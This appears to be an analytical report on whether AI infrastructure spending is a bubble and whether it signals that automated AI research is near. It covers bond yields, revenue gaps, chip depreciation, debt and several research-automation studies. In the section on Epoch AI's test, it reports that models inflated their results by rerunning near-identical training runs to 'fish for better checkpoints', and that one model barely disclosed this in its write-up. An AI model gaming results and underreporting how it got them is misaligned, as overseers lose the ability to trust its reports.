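The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. The thirty-year real yield had passed 3% by August, close to its highest since the 2008 financial crisis. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the increase in ten-year yields between February and September was in real rates, so little of it came from fear of inflation.

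Some observers attribute the rise in bond yields to expectations of growth. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reported that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank said investors might be anticipating an AI productivity boom. Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, thinks that traders are simply becoming more confident about the economy and that yields are still low for an economy in which incomes are growing about 7% a year before adjusting for inflation.

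The data centers could also be raising rates directly, because their owners compete with everyone else for loans. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) connects the rise in real yields to bond sales by both AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界. At that pace they would sell about $350 billion in a year, compared with a US government deficit heading for $1.9 trillion.

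Borrowing by AI companies makes yields harder to interpret as a forecast. If Meta borrows because Mark Zuckerberg expects superintelligence, interest rates rise whether or not the lenders agree with him, and they rise just as much if he turns out to be wrong.

The effect may still be small. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more* agrees that data center spending should push real rates up, but finds that it hasn't changed total investment in the economy much. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead. When AI shares fell in early November over fears of tighter data center rules, long-term yields barely moved. They should have dropped if AI borrowing was holding them up. Brooks calls this a natural experiment, but the election that caused those fears could also have changed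 what investors expected from taxes and government spending.

A rough calculation shows how likely investors could think a boom is, given these yields. Suppose they saw no chance of a boom in 2022, and that expectations of one explain the entire 1.3-point rise in the ten-year real yield since then. With γ at 1, they would now see about a 37% chance that growth jumps to 10% in five years, or a 16% chance that it jumps to 30%. If AI explains only a quarter of the rise, those chances fall to about 10% and 4%.

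Even these figures depend on a formula that leaves out unequal gains, and uncertainty could keep yields low even if investors expected much faster growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate that the companies' capital spending and industry forecasts imply expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk. In their model, this raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, because people who fear a bad outcome still want safe bonds. A rise that small would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes of higher yields in 2026.

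## The case that the spending is a bubble

People who call AI a bubble can mean any of three things, each of which can be true without the others. They may think that companies are building more computing capacity than customers will pay for, that AI shares cost more than the companies' future profits can justify, or that the financing is fragile and a company could run out of money before its revenue arrives.

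Nvidia shows how there can be overbuilding without overpriced shares. Its shares fell 14% on 20 November 2026, after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting. They had lost $2.6 trillion of value in seven weeks, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). That left Nvidia worth roughly $3.1 trillion, or about 12 times a year's profit at its latest quarterly rate, which is a low price for a company whose sales had just doubled. Shareholders seem to have expected profits to fall, perhaps because customers had bought more chips than they could use profitably. If so, customers had overbuilt, but Nvidia's shares weren't necessarily overpriced.

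Investors could also overpay for Anthropic even if every computer it rents is in use. A data center with eager customers can still bankrupt its owner if it opens a year late and the loan comes due before then.

### Cahn's $600 billion question

The best-known argument that companies are overbuilding comes from David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. His June 2024 article *AI’s $600B Question* starts from Nvidia's forecast sales of about $150 billion a year. Cahn doubled this because chips are only about half the cost of owning a data center, with energy, buildings and backup generators making up the rest. He doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin. AI therefore had to bring in $600 billion for each year of chip purchases.

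Cahn then made a generous estimate of AI revenue. He assumed $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for six others, including Oracle and Tesla. Even with a few more companies added, the shortfall was about $500 billion.

Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, which makes the required revenue almost three times as large. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia forecasts growth of about 75% in its next financial year. If Nvidia meets that forecast, the required revenue will be larger still. The last row assumes that data centers keep their 93% share of Nvidia's sales.

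| Basis | Nvidia's yearly data center sales | Cost of the whole data centers | AI revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn's figures, June 2024 | $150bn | $300bn | $600bn |
| Latest quarter, times four | $430bn | $861bn | $1.7tn |
| Forecast for the year to January 2028 | about $690bn | $1.4tn | $2.8tn |

Actual AI revenue is much lower. OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Adding the AI sales that Microsoft and Amazon reported earlier in the year brings the total to about $180 billion, but this counts some money twice because both companies rent computers to the two developers. The total also excludes Google's AI sales. Current revenue is therefore perhaps 7% to 10% of the required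 amount, which fits Sekhon's admission that revenue doesn't sustain the spending.

But in June 2024 OpenAI, by far the largest seller of AI, had revenue of $3.4 billion, less than 1% of the requirement. The gap has widened in dollars, even though revenue has grown much faster than the spending. If AI revenue tripled every year and Nvidia's sales grew by 75%, revenue would catch up in four or five years. It is doubtful that revenue can keep tripling, since OpenAI's has been flat for two months.

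Cahn's other predictions from 2024 have mostly failed so far. He thought the chip shortage was over, that Nvidia's next chip would bring a "final surge" of demand, and that competition would push the price of computing down toward the cost of running the machines. Nvidia's quarterly sales have roughly quadrupled since then. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on expensive short-term computing, and SpaceX charges its tenants well above the usual rent. He also expected investors to be the main losers, and he may have been early rather than wrong about that. Nvidia was worth about $3.3 trillion when he wrote and slightly less on 20 November 2026.

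### One year's chips and several years' sales

Cahn compares the $1.7 trillion that one year's chips must earn over their whole lives with the $180 billion that AI earns in a single year, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. If the chips last five years, they have to bring in about $340 billion a year. Revenue would have to reach $1.7 trillion a year only after companies had bought chips at the current rate for five years, when five years' worth of chips would be running at once.

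The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz spreads $431 billion of capital spending over five years, or $86 billion a year, and adds $22 billion a year of interest at 5%. If 60% of revenue is left to pay these costs, the data centers' owners need $180 billion of revenue a year. The same method gives about $300 billion a year for the roughly $730 billion that the big four expect to spend in 2026.

Computers bought in earlier years also have to earn back their cost. *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, from the investment newsletter anomalyinvestments, counts about $1.6 trillion of AI infrastructure commitments by the largest technology companies between 2023 and 2026. By Tunguz's method, that total would require about $670 billion of revenue a year. Current revenue would have to grow almost fourfold, much less than the tenfold growth in Cahn's version. Some of the computers also earn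 money that nobody labels as AI revenue, such as the extra advertising Meta sells with better models.

Another comparison suggests that AI revenue has risen slightly relative to capital spending. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* estimates that AI brought in $40 to $60 billion in 2025, about 15 cents for each dollar of AI capital spending. Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence* puts that spending at $765 billion for 2026, so revenue of $120 to $180 billion would be 16 to 24 cents on the dollar. However, Goldman infers its figure from analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's sales, so neither that figure nor its projection of $1.6 trillion a year by 2031 is evidence that customers will want that much computing.

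### "Nothing short of AGI"

Cahn returned to the question in 2025, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*. By then people were discussing 100 or even 250 gigawatts of new data centers, and he wrote that only AGI could justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were mainly trying to sell existing AI to more customers, while Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were spending on a scale that only AGI could explain.

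Cahn asked readers to imagine two probabilities of AGI, one implied by the spending and one based on what scientists believed, and he thought the two were moving apart. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, was dead. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, expected "a decade of agents" instead of AGI in 2027. GPT-5 had seemed a modest improvement. Cahn also thought the boom might delay AGI, because researchers were being hired out of PhD programs and money was being concentrated on a single approach.

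A rough calculation suggests that Cahn was too pessimistic about 100 gigawatts. At $10 to $15 million a megawatt, that much computing would cost $1 to $1.5 trillion a year. A reader replied under the essay that AI could create trillions of dollars of value with modest gains. If it raised world output by 3%, for instance, that would be worth $3.3 trillion a year, and AI companies could pay for 100 gigawatts by capturing about 30% to 45% of it. This wouldn't require AGI. Cahn's claim looks much more reasonable for 250 gigawatts, which would cost $2.5 to $3.8 trillion a year, so even capturing the whole gain might not be enough.

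Cahn's evidence about timelines is out of date. Models kept improving quickly in 2026, Anthropic said that its own research had sped up, and senior people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI predicted recursive self-improvement by 2027 or 2028. They work for companies that benefit from that belief, but the people whose doubts Cahn cited also worked for such companies or had recently left them. His forecasts for 2026 held up better. *AI in 2026* predicted delays to data centers and faster adoption by users, and both happened. It also predicted delays to AGI, which are harder to judge because companies define AGI differently.

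### Do customers get their money's worth?

AI companies can't keep raising revenue if their customers don't benefit. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds clearer gains on individual tasks than across whole companies. In experiments, ChatGPT made professional writing faster and better, and an AI assistant made customer support staff more productive, especially the inexperienced ones. But a 2025 McKinsey survey found that many companies using AI had trouble turning trials into larger gains. A 2026 PwC study found that the returns went mostly to companies that already had other strengths.

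One explanation for the thin returns in 2025 is that companies have to reorganise their work before they benefit from AI. They pay for software, training and new procedures up front, so measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. The thin returns are therefore weak evidence that returns will stay thin. The delay matters more to chip owners, because customers who take ten years to reorganise will benefit after today's chips have worn out.

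Fast revenue growth is the best reply to this argument. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and customers who pay for what they use can stop at any time. Some may still have been experimenting, but so many customers probably wouldn't keep using more of something that didn't help.

Some AI revenue also replaces revenue a company already had. Alphabet's shares fell 13% on 29 October, their worst day on record, after growth in search advertising slowed. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that growth slowed partly because people were using Google's AI Mode. Cahn's sum requires new revenue, so a dollar of AI sales that costs Google 50 cents of advertising revenue should count as only 50 cents.

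### Suppliers who fund their customers

Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and also invests in them. Critics call this circular financing, because some of the money Nvidia invests comes back to it as sales.

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on Nvidia's chips. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the chips cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit, and it owns shares in the developer. If the developer's customers eventually pay enough, the deal is much like a car maker's loans to its buyers. If they don't, Nvidia has exchanged chips that cost $2.5 billion to make for worthless shares. Nvidia can bear that loss, but anyone who bought its stock at 25 times its profit has paid far too much, because the profit included a sale that Nvidia funded itself.

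A reader's comment under Cahn's 2025 essay quotes him as telling Goldman Sachs that for every dollar that comes in at the top, "Nvidia keeps $1.20 today". This is possible because AI companies spend money from investors and lenders as well as from customers. By the figures above, Nvidia now makes more than $2 in data center sales for every dollar of AI revenue.

It is unclear how much of this spending is circular. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products in the quarter. Those companies have other profitable businesses and don't need Nvidia's help. Specialist AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Their share rose from 31% to 44%, so Nvidia increasingly depends on a group that includes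 many companies with little cash of their own. The largest cloud companies' purchases aren't entirely independent either, since they buy partly to serve OpenAI and Anthropic, in which several of them have invested.

IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* argues that the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could end many of these deals and force AI companies to cut or delay their spending. Nvidia's forecasts show no sign of this yet. It expects sales of $130 billion in the current quarter, although that quarter has an extra week. It also raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion. If the full $390 billion went into products sold at Nvidia's forecast margin, it would support about $1.4 trillion of sales, or three years' worth at the latest rate.

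Nvidia's profits, $65.3 billion in the quarter, are part of what the data centers cost, so they don't show whether its customers are overbuilding. They do show that Nvidia could survive a slump, but it has promised to buy so many components that a sudden one would hurt it badly.

The accounting investigation may have nothing to do with circular financing. Reuters and The New York Times couldn't say which issues the regulator was examining, but both pointed to a change in Nvidia's reporting of sales by country that removed Singapore from its figures. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* says the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. Nvidia's shares fell again on 4 December after a report that its quarterly filing would be late, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).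 If Nvidia had to restate its sales, Cahn's calculation would change.

### How long does a chip last?

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, has accused the big technology companies of exaggerating their profits by overestimating how long their chips will last. He wrote on X in November 2025 that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He estimated that this would inflate Oracle's 2028 profit by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%.

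Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years. If it spends $200 billion in 2026 and 65% goes on servers and networking, that equipment costs $130 billion. Depreciating it over six years would reduce profit by about $22 billion a year, compared with $43 billion a year over three years. The difference is about a fifth of Alphabet's current yearly profit, before tax.

But the assumed life of the equipment affects when its cost is reported, not the total. If Alphabet bought $130 billion of equipment every year, its annual depreciation charge would eventually reach $130 billion under either assumption. It would be depreciating either six years' purchases at about $22 billion each or three years' purchases at about $43 billion each. Assuming a longer life raises reported profit while spending is growing fast, as it is now. Investors can avoid the problem by looking at free cash flow, which counts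 the whole cost at once.

How long the chips actually last matters more than how companies account for them. The table applies Tunguz's method to the big four's $730 billion of spending for 2026 and shows how much yearly revenue the investment needs. The figures are somewhat too high because they assume buildings wear out as quickly as chips.

| Useful life | Interest at 5% | Interest at 8.5%, roughly what Oracle pays |
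|---|---|---|
| Three years | $466bn | $509bn |
| Five years | $304bn | $347bn |
| Six years | $264bn | $306bn |

The evidence from 2026 is mostly against Burry so far. Computing has been scarce, so owners have had little reason to retire working chips. Microsoft said customers had already contracted for many of its new chips for most of their useful lives. Those customers bear most of the risk that the chips become obsolete, provided they can pay. But a shortage makes old chips look more durable than they are, and Burry's estimate runs to 2028, so it is too early to call him wrong.

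Burry's later bet was about share prices. Fortune reported in July 2026 that he was betting against the machinery maker Caterpillar, whose shares had risen 172% and which he considered one of the market's most overvalued AI trades. An analyst replied that the rise reflected a lasting change in Caterpillar's business. Burry could be right about either Caterpillar or chips and wrong about the other.

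### Does cheaper AI fill data centers or empty them?

The cost of doing a given task with AI keeps falling, as defenders of the spending often point out, but this helps data center owners only if customers respond by buying a lot more. If the price of a task halves, customers who buy three times as many spend 50% more in total, while customers who buy one and a half times as many spend 25% less. Anthropic's growth suggests that demand has been responding strongly, partly because cheaper models make it affordable to run agents for hours on a single job. OpenAI's two flat months could be an early sign of the opposite, but its customers may have moved to a rival.

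Growing demand for AI wouldn't necessarily preserve the value of old chips. AI can get cheaper through better software, which lets old chips do more work, or through better chips, which compete with the old ones. In 2024, Cahn gave the example of Nvidia's B100, which he said performed 2.5 times as well as its predecessor for 25% more money. If the old chip cost $100, the new one would cost $125. The old chip does 40% as much work, so a buyer who could get either would pay at most $50 for it, half its original price, even though it still works perfectly.

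A shortage of new chips keeps old ones in use, because customers take whatever they can get. A shortage of electricity gives owners a reason to replace old chips sooner. Suppose an owner has 100 megawatts of old chips that earn $1 billion a year, and can't get any more power. New chips that did 2.5 times the work with the same electricity could earn $2.5 billion a year at the same price per task. At Nvidia's usual price of about $35 billion a gigawatt, they would cost $3.5 billion, or $0.7 billion a year over five years. The owner would make more money by replacing the old chips, even if they were fully used. Power is already scarce at several Stargate sites, so full data centers today don't guarantee that their chips will stay in use for six years.

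### Debt

CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026) attributes the mid-October AI sell-off partly to fear that rising interest rates would hurt AI investment. The table above suggests that their direct effect is moderate. Raising the interest rate from 5% to 8.5% adds about 14% to the revenue needed over five years, while cutting the chips' life to three years adds over 50%. Higher rates are more dangerous for companies that must keep finding new lenders, as Oracle's record insurance costs show.

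The length of a loan matters as much as its size. Tunguz cites a Bloomberg report that Alphabet planned the first hundred-year bond from a technology company since the dot-com era. For Alphabet this is about the safest kind of debt, even though chips last six years, because the bond's buyers take the risk that AI disappoints, and Alphabet doesn't have to find new lenders if it does.

Pessimists who expected funding to run out have been wrong about the industry so far, since Anthropic raised roughly $81 billion in November, but they have a stronger case about the weaker borrowers. *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that most American shares rose when AI shares fell on 4 December, so investors seemed worried about AI companies in particular.

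### Can statistics detect a bubble?

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* sets out several tests for bubbles but doesn't run any of them. Wang and Chen describe how a future study could use daily share prices, company accounts and measures of hype. Their simplest measure is

residual exuberance = log(market price) − log(estimated fundamental value)

An asset's fundamental value is what its expected future cash flows are worth today. If a share costs $150 and the estimate of its fundamental value is $100, the measure is about 0.41. A positive number may mean that the share is overpriced, or that whoever made the estimate missed something valuable.

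Other tests look for unusual patterns in prices. Explosive-root tests, known as SADF and GSADF, fit an equation in which today's price change depends on yesterday's price:

Δy = α + βy₋₁ + recent changes + error

In normal markets β is about zero or slightly negative, so a high price doesn't lead to further gains. If β is clearly positive, the price grows faster the higher it gets. Another method, called LPPL, tests for growth that is faster than exponential, with swings that come closer together before a possible crash. But a company's sales can grow explosively too. Anthropic's more than doubled in each of two successive quarters of 2026, and a price that only kept pace with those sales would be flagged as a bubble. Wang and Chen therefore recommend also testing ratios such as price to sales.

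They concluded, from published evidence and their own judgment, that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. They considered the large, profitable infrastructure companies the best supported and worried most about private model developers, speculative data center projects and application companies with thin profits. The table compares their reasons with what has happened since May 2026.

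| Part of the industry | What supports it | Main worry | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | real sales and high margins | customers order too much during a shortage | Nvidia's quarterly sales rose from $81.6bn to $115.8bn, but its shares fell sharply |
| Cloud companies | many business customers | they build to defend themselves and earn low returns | AWS grew faster, but Amazon's free cash flow turned negative |
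| Data centers and power | scarce electricity | debts outlast the equipment | insurance on Oracle's debt reached a record price |
| Model developers | fast adoption | computing costs and cheap rivals | Anthropic listed at about $1.75tn; OpenAI missed its target |

Investors have not followed this ranking. They sold Nvidia, which it places in one of the best-supported groups, and paid more for Anthropic, which it places in one of the most doubtful. Wang and Chen could still be right, because a good business can be overpriced and Nvidia was also dealing with a regulator. Wang and Chen also cite research showing that a steep rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely but doesn't make average returns worse, so an investor who sees every sign of a bubble can still lose money by selling.

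### Railways, electricity and telephone cables

Investors have often lost money on technologies that succeeded. Wang and Chen's examples include railways, where companies overbuilt and borrowed too much, and the fiber-optic cables that telecom companies laid around 2000. People eventually used the cables, but often too late for those who had paid for them. Electricity was slower to pay off because its full benefits came only after businesses had reorganised their work around it.

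A hypothetical railway shows how this happens. It costs $100 million to build and makes an operating profit of $4 million a year. Its owners borrowed $80 million at 6%, so their interest of $4.8 million a year exceeds the profit, and they go bankrupt. A new owner buys the line for $50 million and earns 8% a year. The trains keep running throughout and the towns along the line are better off, but the original shareholders lose everything.

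Cahn accepts the comparison with railways but thinks it is too favorable to data centers. The owner of the only track between two cities can charge high prices, whereas a data center's customers can rent similar chips from many other companies. He also points out that much better chips come out every few years, which doesn't happen with railway track. Someone who took over a bankrupt railway could run it for decades, but the chips in a bankrupt AI data center would have only a few years left, and about two-thirds of the original money went on such short-lived equipment. The buildings and the power connection would still be useful. So would any AI models and research methods that the computers had helped to produce, but those would usually belong to the data center's tenant.

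## Whether the spending is evidence that self-improvement is near

The spending is weak evidence that automated AI research is close, because companies might well spend this much even if it were a long way off. Some people find the spending more telling because AI developers can see how well their unreleased models do research. They argue that developers and their backers wouldn't be risking hundreds of billions of dollars unless they knew that automated research was close. Direct tests of AI as a researcher are better evidence, and the results from 2026 are mixed.

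### Spending as a forecast

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the research organisation RAND, lists company investment among the ways to forecast AGI, alongside expert polls, prediction markets and trends in compute. It describes this investment as an implicit forecast by companies with "skin in the game". The survey puts the big technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year as of early 2025, and that spending has since more than doubled. By comparison, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade.

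Cyc is a poor comparison because it was one software project, while the $300 billion pays for a whole industry's chips and buildings. Railways and fiber-optic cables are closer in scale, and investors paid for them without knowing when enough customers would come.

Sarma and colleagues add several cautions. The companies that invest the most often make the boldest forecasts, so the forecasts and the budgets can reinforce each other without independent confirmation. A company may also spend because falling behind would be catastrophic, as in Zuckerberg's argument for building early. And a few very rich companies have few other investments that look as attractive, so the totals may partly reflect how concentrated the industry is. The survey is itself somewhat circular, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which RAND's researchers then checked and revised.

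### How far the spending should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the probability that self-improvement is near, given the spending:

P(near | spending) = P(spending | near) × P(near) / P(spending)

Here "near" means that AI will do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028. Suppose someone thought this had a 20% chance before looking at any budgets. They also think companies would be 90% likely to spend this much if self-improvement is near, and 60% likely if it isn't.

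Self-improvement is near in 200 of 1,000 imaginary worlds, and companies spend this much on data centers in 180 of those 200. They also spend this much in 480 of the 800 worlds where it isn't near. Self-improvement is therefore near in 180 of the 660 worlds with this much spending, so the spending raises the estimate only from 20% to 27%.

The answer depends mostly on how likely the spending would be if self-improvement weren't near. The table varies that likelihood and keeps the 90% fixed.

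| Chance of this much spending if self-improvement isn't near | Estimate, starting from 20% | Estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 90% |
| 30% | 43% | 75% |
| 60% | 27% | 60% |
| 80% | 22% | 53% |
| 90% | 20% | 50% |

The spending would be strong evidence if hardly anyone would build on this scale without inside knowledge, as in the top row. But there are other good explanations. Cloud customers have signed almost $2.5 trillion of orders, so suppose there is a 30% chance that ordinary demand alone would have produced this much spending. That gives an estimate of 43%. Adding a separate 30% chance that fear of losing the race would have been enough lowers the estimate to 31%, and adding a 20% chance for easy money (high share prices and willing lenders) lowers it to 27%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the causes aren't independent and several that are too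 weak alone could be enough together.

Once one of the big four companies has started building, the others' decisions to follow are much weaker evidence, because the four watch and fear one another and three of them rent computers to the same two developers. If the four companies were independent, each with the same 90% and 60%, their spending would raise the estimate from 20% to 56%.

### What insiders know

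Insiders do have private knowledge. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, finds that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases for evidence about automated AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. So it is reasonable to ask whether insiders' spending reveals what they won't publish.

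But the evidence doesn't settle the question even for people who have seen it. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

Much of the money for data centers comes from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and various lenders, who know less about the research than OpenAI and Anthropic do. Alphabet has a leading laboratory and is spending about $200 billion in 2026, but its safety documents don't suggest a secret breakthrough. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google's report on its Gemini 4 Argon model lists two thresholds, one for automating machine-learning research and one for accelerating it, as not reached. FutureSearch gives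 a roughly 30% chance that Google reports crossing a threshold by the end of 2027.

The timing also counts against the inference. In early 2025, companies already planned to spend more than $300 billion, but the acceleration that METR estimates at Anthropic is relative to a period that ended in October 2025. The plans can't have been a reaction to that acceleration, though the companies may have foreseen it.

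If a developer turned away profitable customers to free up chips for research, that would be stronger evidence than its total spending, because ordinary demand can't explain giving up money today. Dylan Patel thinks Anthropic has begun to do this, but his only evidence is a slowdown in its revenue growth.

### Did OpenAI get its research intern?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that, "according to our measurements", the company had met its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. The paper defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) also attributes the result to the company's own metrics. OpenAI therefore set the goal, chose the measurements and judged the outcome.

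Its best-known figure is that by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person in the research organisation worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If three agents each spend a day on the same bug and a researcher keeps one fix, that counts as three days of work. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI says its compute had grown a lot too.

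The figures on completed tasks are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

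An intern can need help and still be useful, so OpenAI's claim is believable under its own definition. OpenAI's next goal, a fully automated researcher by March 2028, requires much more independence. The company says it is making strong progress toward this goal, but the September figures are mostly about agents working for researchers who have already decided what they want.

### Two tests of AI at research

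Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a useful training method by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to improve on a strong existing way of training a language model. It compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper.

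On a generous reading, Sol's method gained 35% as much as SDPO did. But it slowed training, and for the same training time it gained only 15% as much. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. If a useless method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its final write-up. If a person has to check every result for tricks like this, the AI saves much less time.

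The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher but still didn't match the SDPO paper, even though it had probably seen the paper in training. The model therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

This is a demanding test based on a single invention. Epoch AI compared the models with a human method that had already succeeded, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably fail to match it too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, which makes its failure especially hard to interpret. Anthropic's own researchers may have something much better. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast, with recent models scoring far higher than models from a year ago would have.

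Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that had no single score to improve. They gave each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, the research question from one of two papers that weren't yet public. One question was whether a language model's personality could be broken down into traits that could be controlled separately. The other was how to build an alarm that would detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data was becoming less accurate. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars of computing, and tools for reviewing their own drafts. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as they would for a conference.

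The papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents started with reasonable ideas but dropped them after small, poorly designed experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the project. Both runs ended with more than half of the model-usage budget unspent.

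The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the team's poll beforehand had expected technical errors that the agents couldn't resolve. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, perhaps because they had no single number to raise.

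The study has clear limits. It covers two papers and five runs, and the reviewers had already answered the questions their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. The core team is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, though it included collaborators with other views and published its logs. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

### Code, mathematics and judgment

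The evidence that self-improvement is near is strongest for tasks with a clear right answer. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024, though the company thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, argues that AI now automates a major part of AI research because it writes so much of the code. It cites METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI completes about half the time, which grew from tasks that take a person about 30 seconds in 2022 to tasks that take about 12 hours by 2026.

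Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10%.

AI can also beat people at research when the goal is precise enough. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to find better ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than the weak model, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

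In all these cases, a person had chosen the problem and there was a way to check the answer. A researcher also has to decide which of fifty ideas to test with this week's compute, and whether a bad result means the idea is wrong or only that the experiment was badly designed. Even a model that could prove any theorem would still need to decide which theorem would help build better AI. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, only one of which is building code and datasets.

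This kind of judgment is hard to train, because a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. AI reviewers could provide faster feedback, and they rejected the weak drafts in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments. But since both papers were bad, the experiments couldn't test whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the same team, explains how the remaining human work could hold back progress. If AI does a share s of the work k times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

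1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster research as a whole can go, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster, research goes only about twice as fast. If it does 90% of the work at that speed, research goes about nine times as fast. Speeding up the last 10% as well would raise the overall gain to a hundred times.

But AI progress might not need much open-ended research. Developers could make a lot of progress by improving well-defined scores, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be essential. METR's study of Anthropic helps here because it examines how fast the models are improving, whatever kind of work causes it.

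*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The update calculates that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

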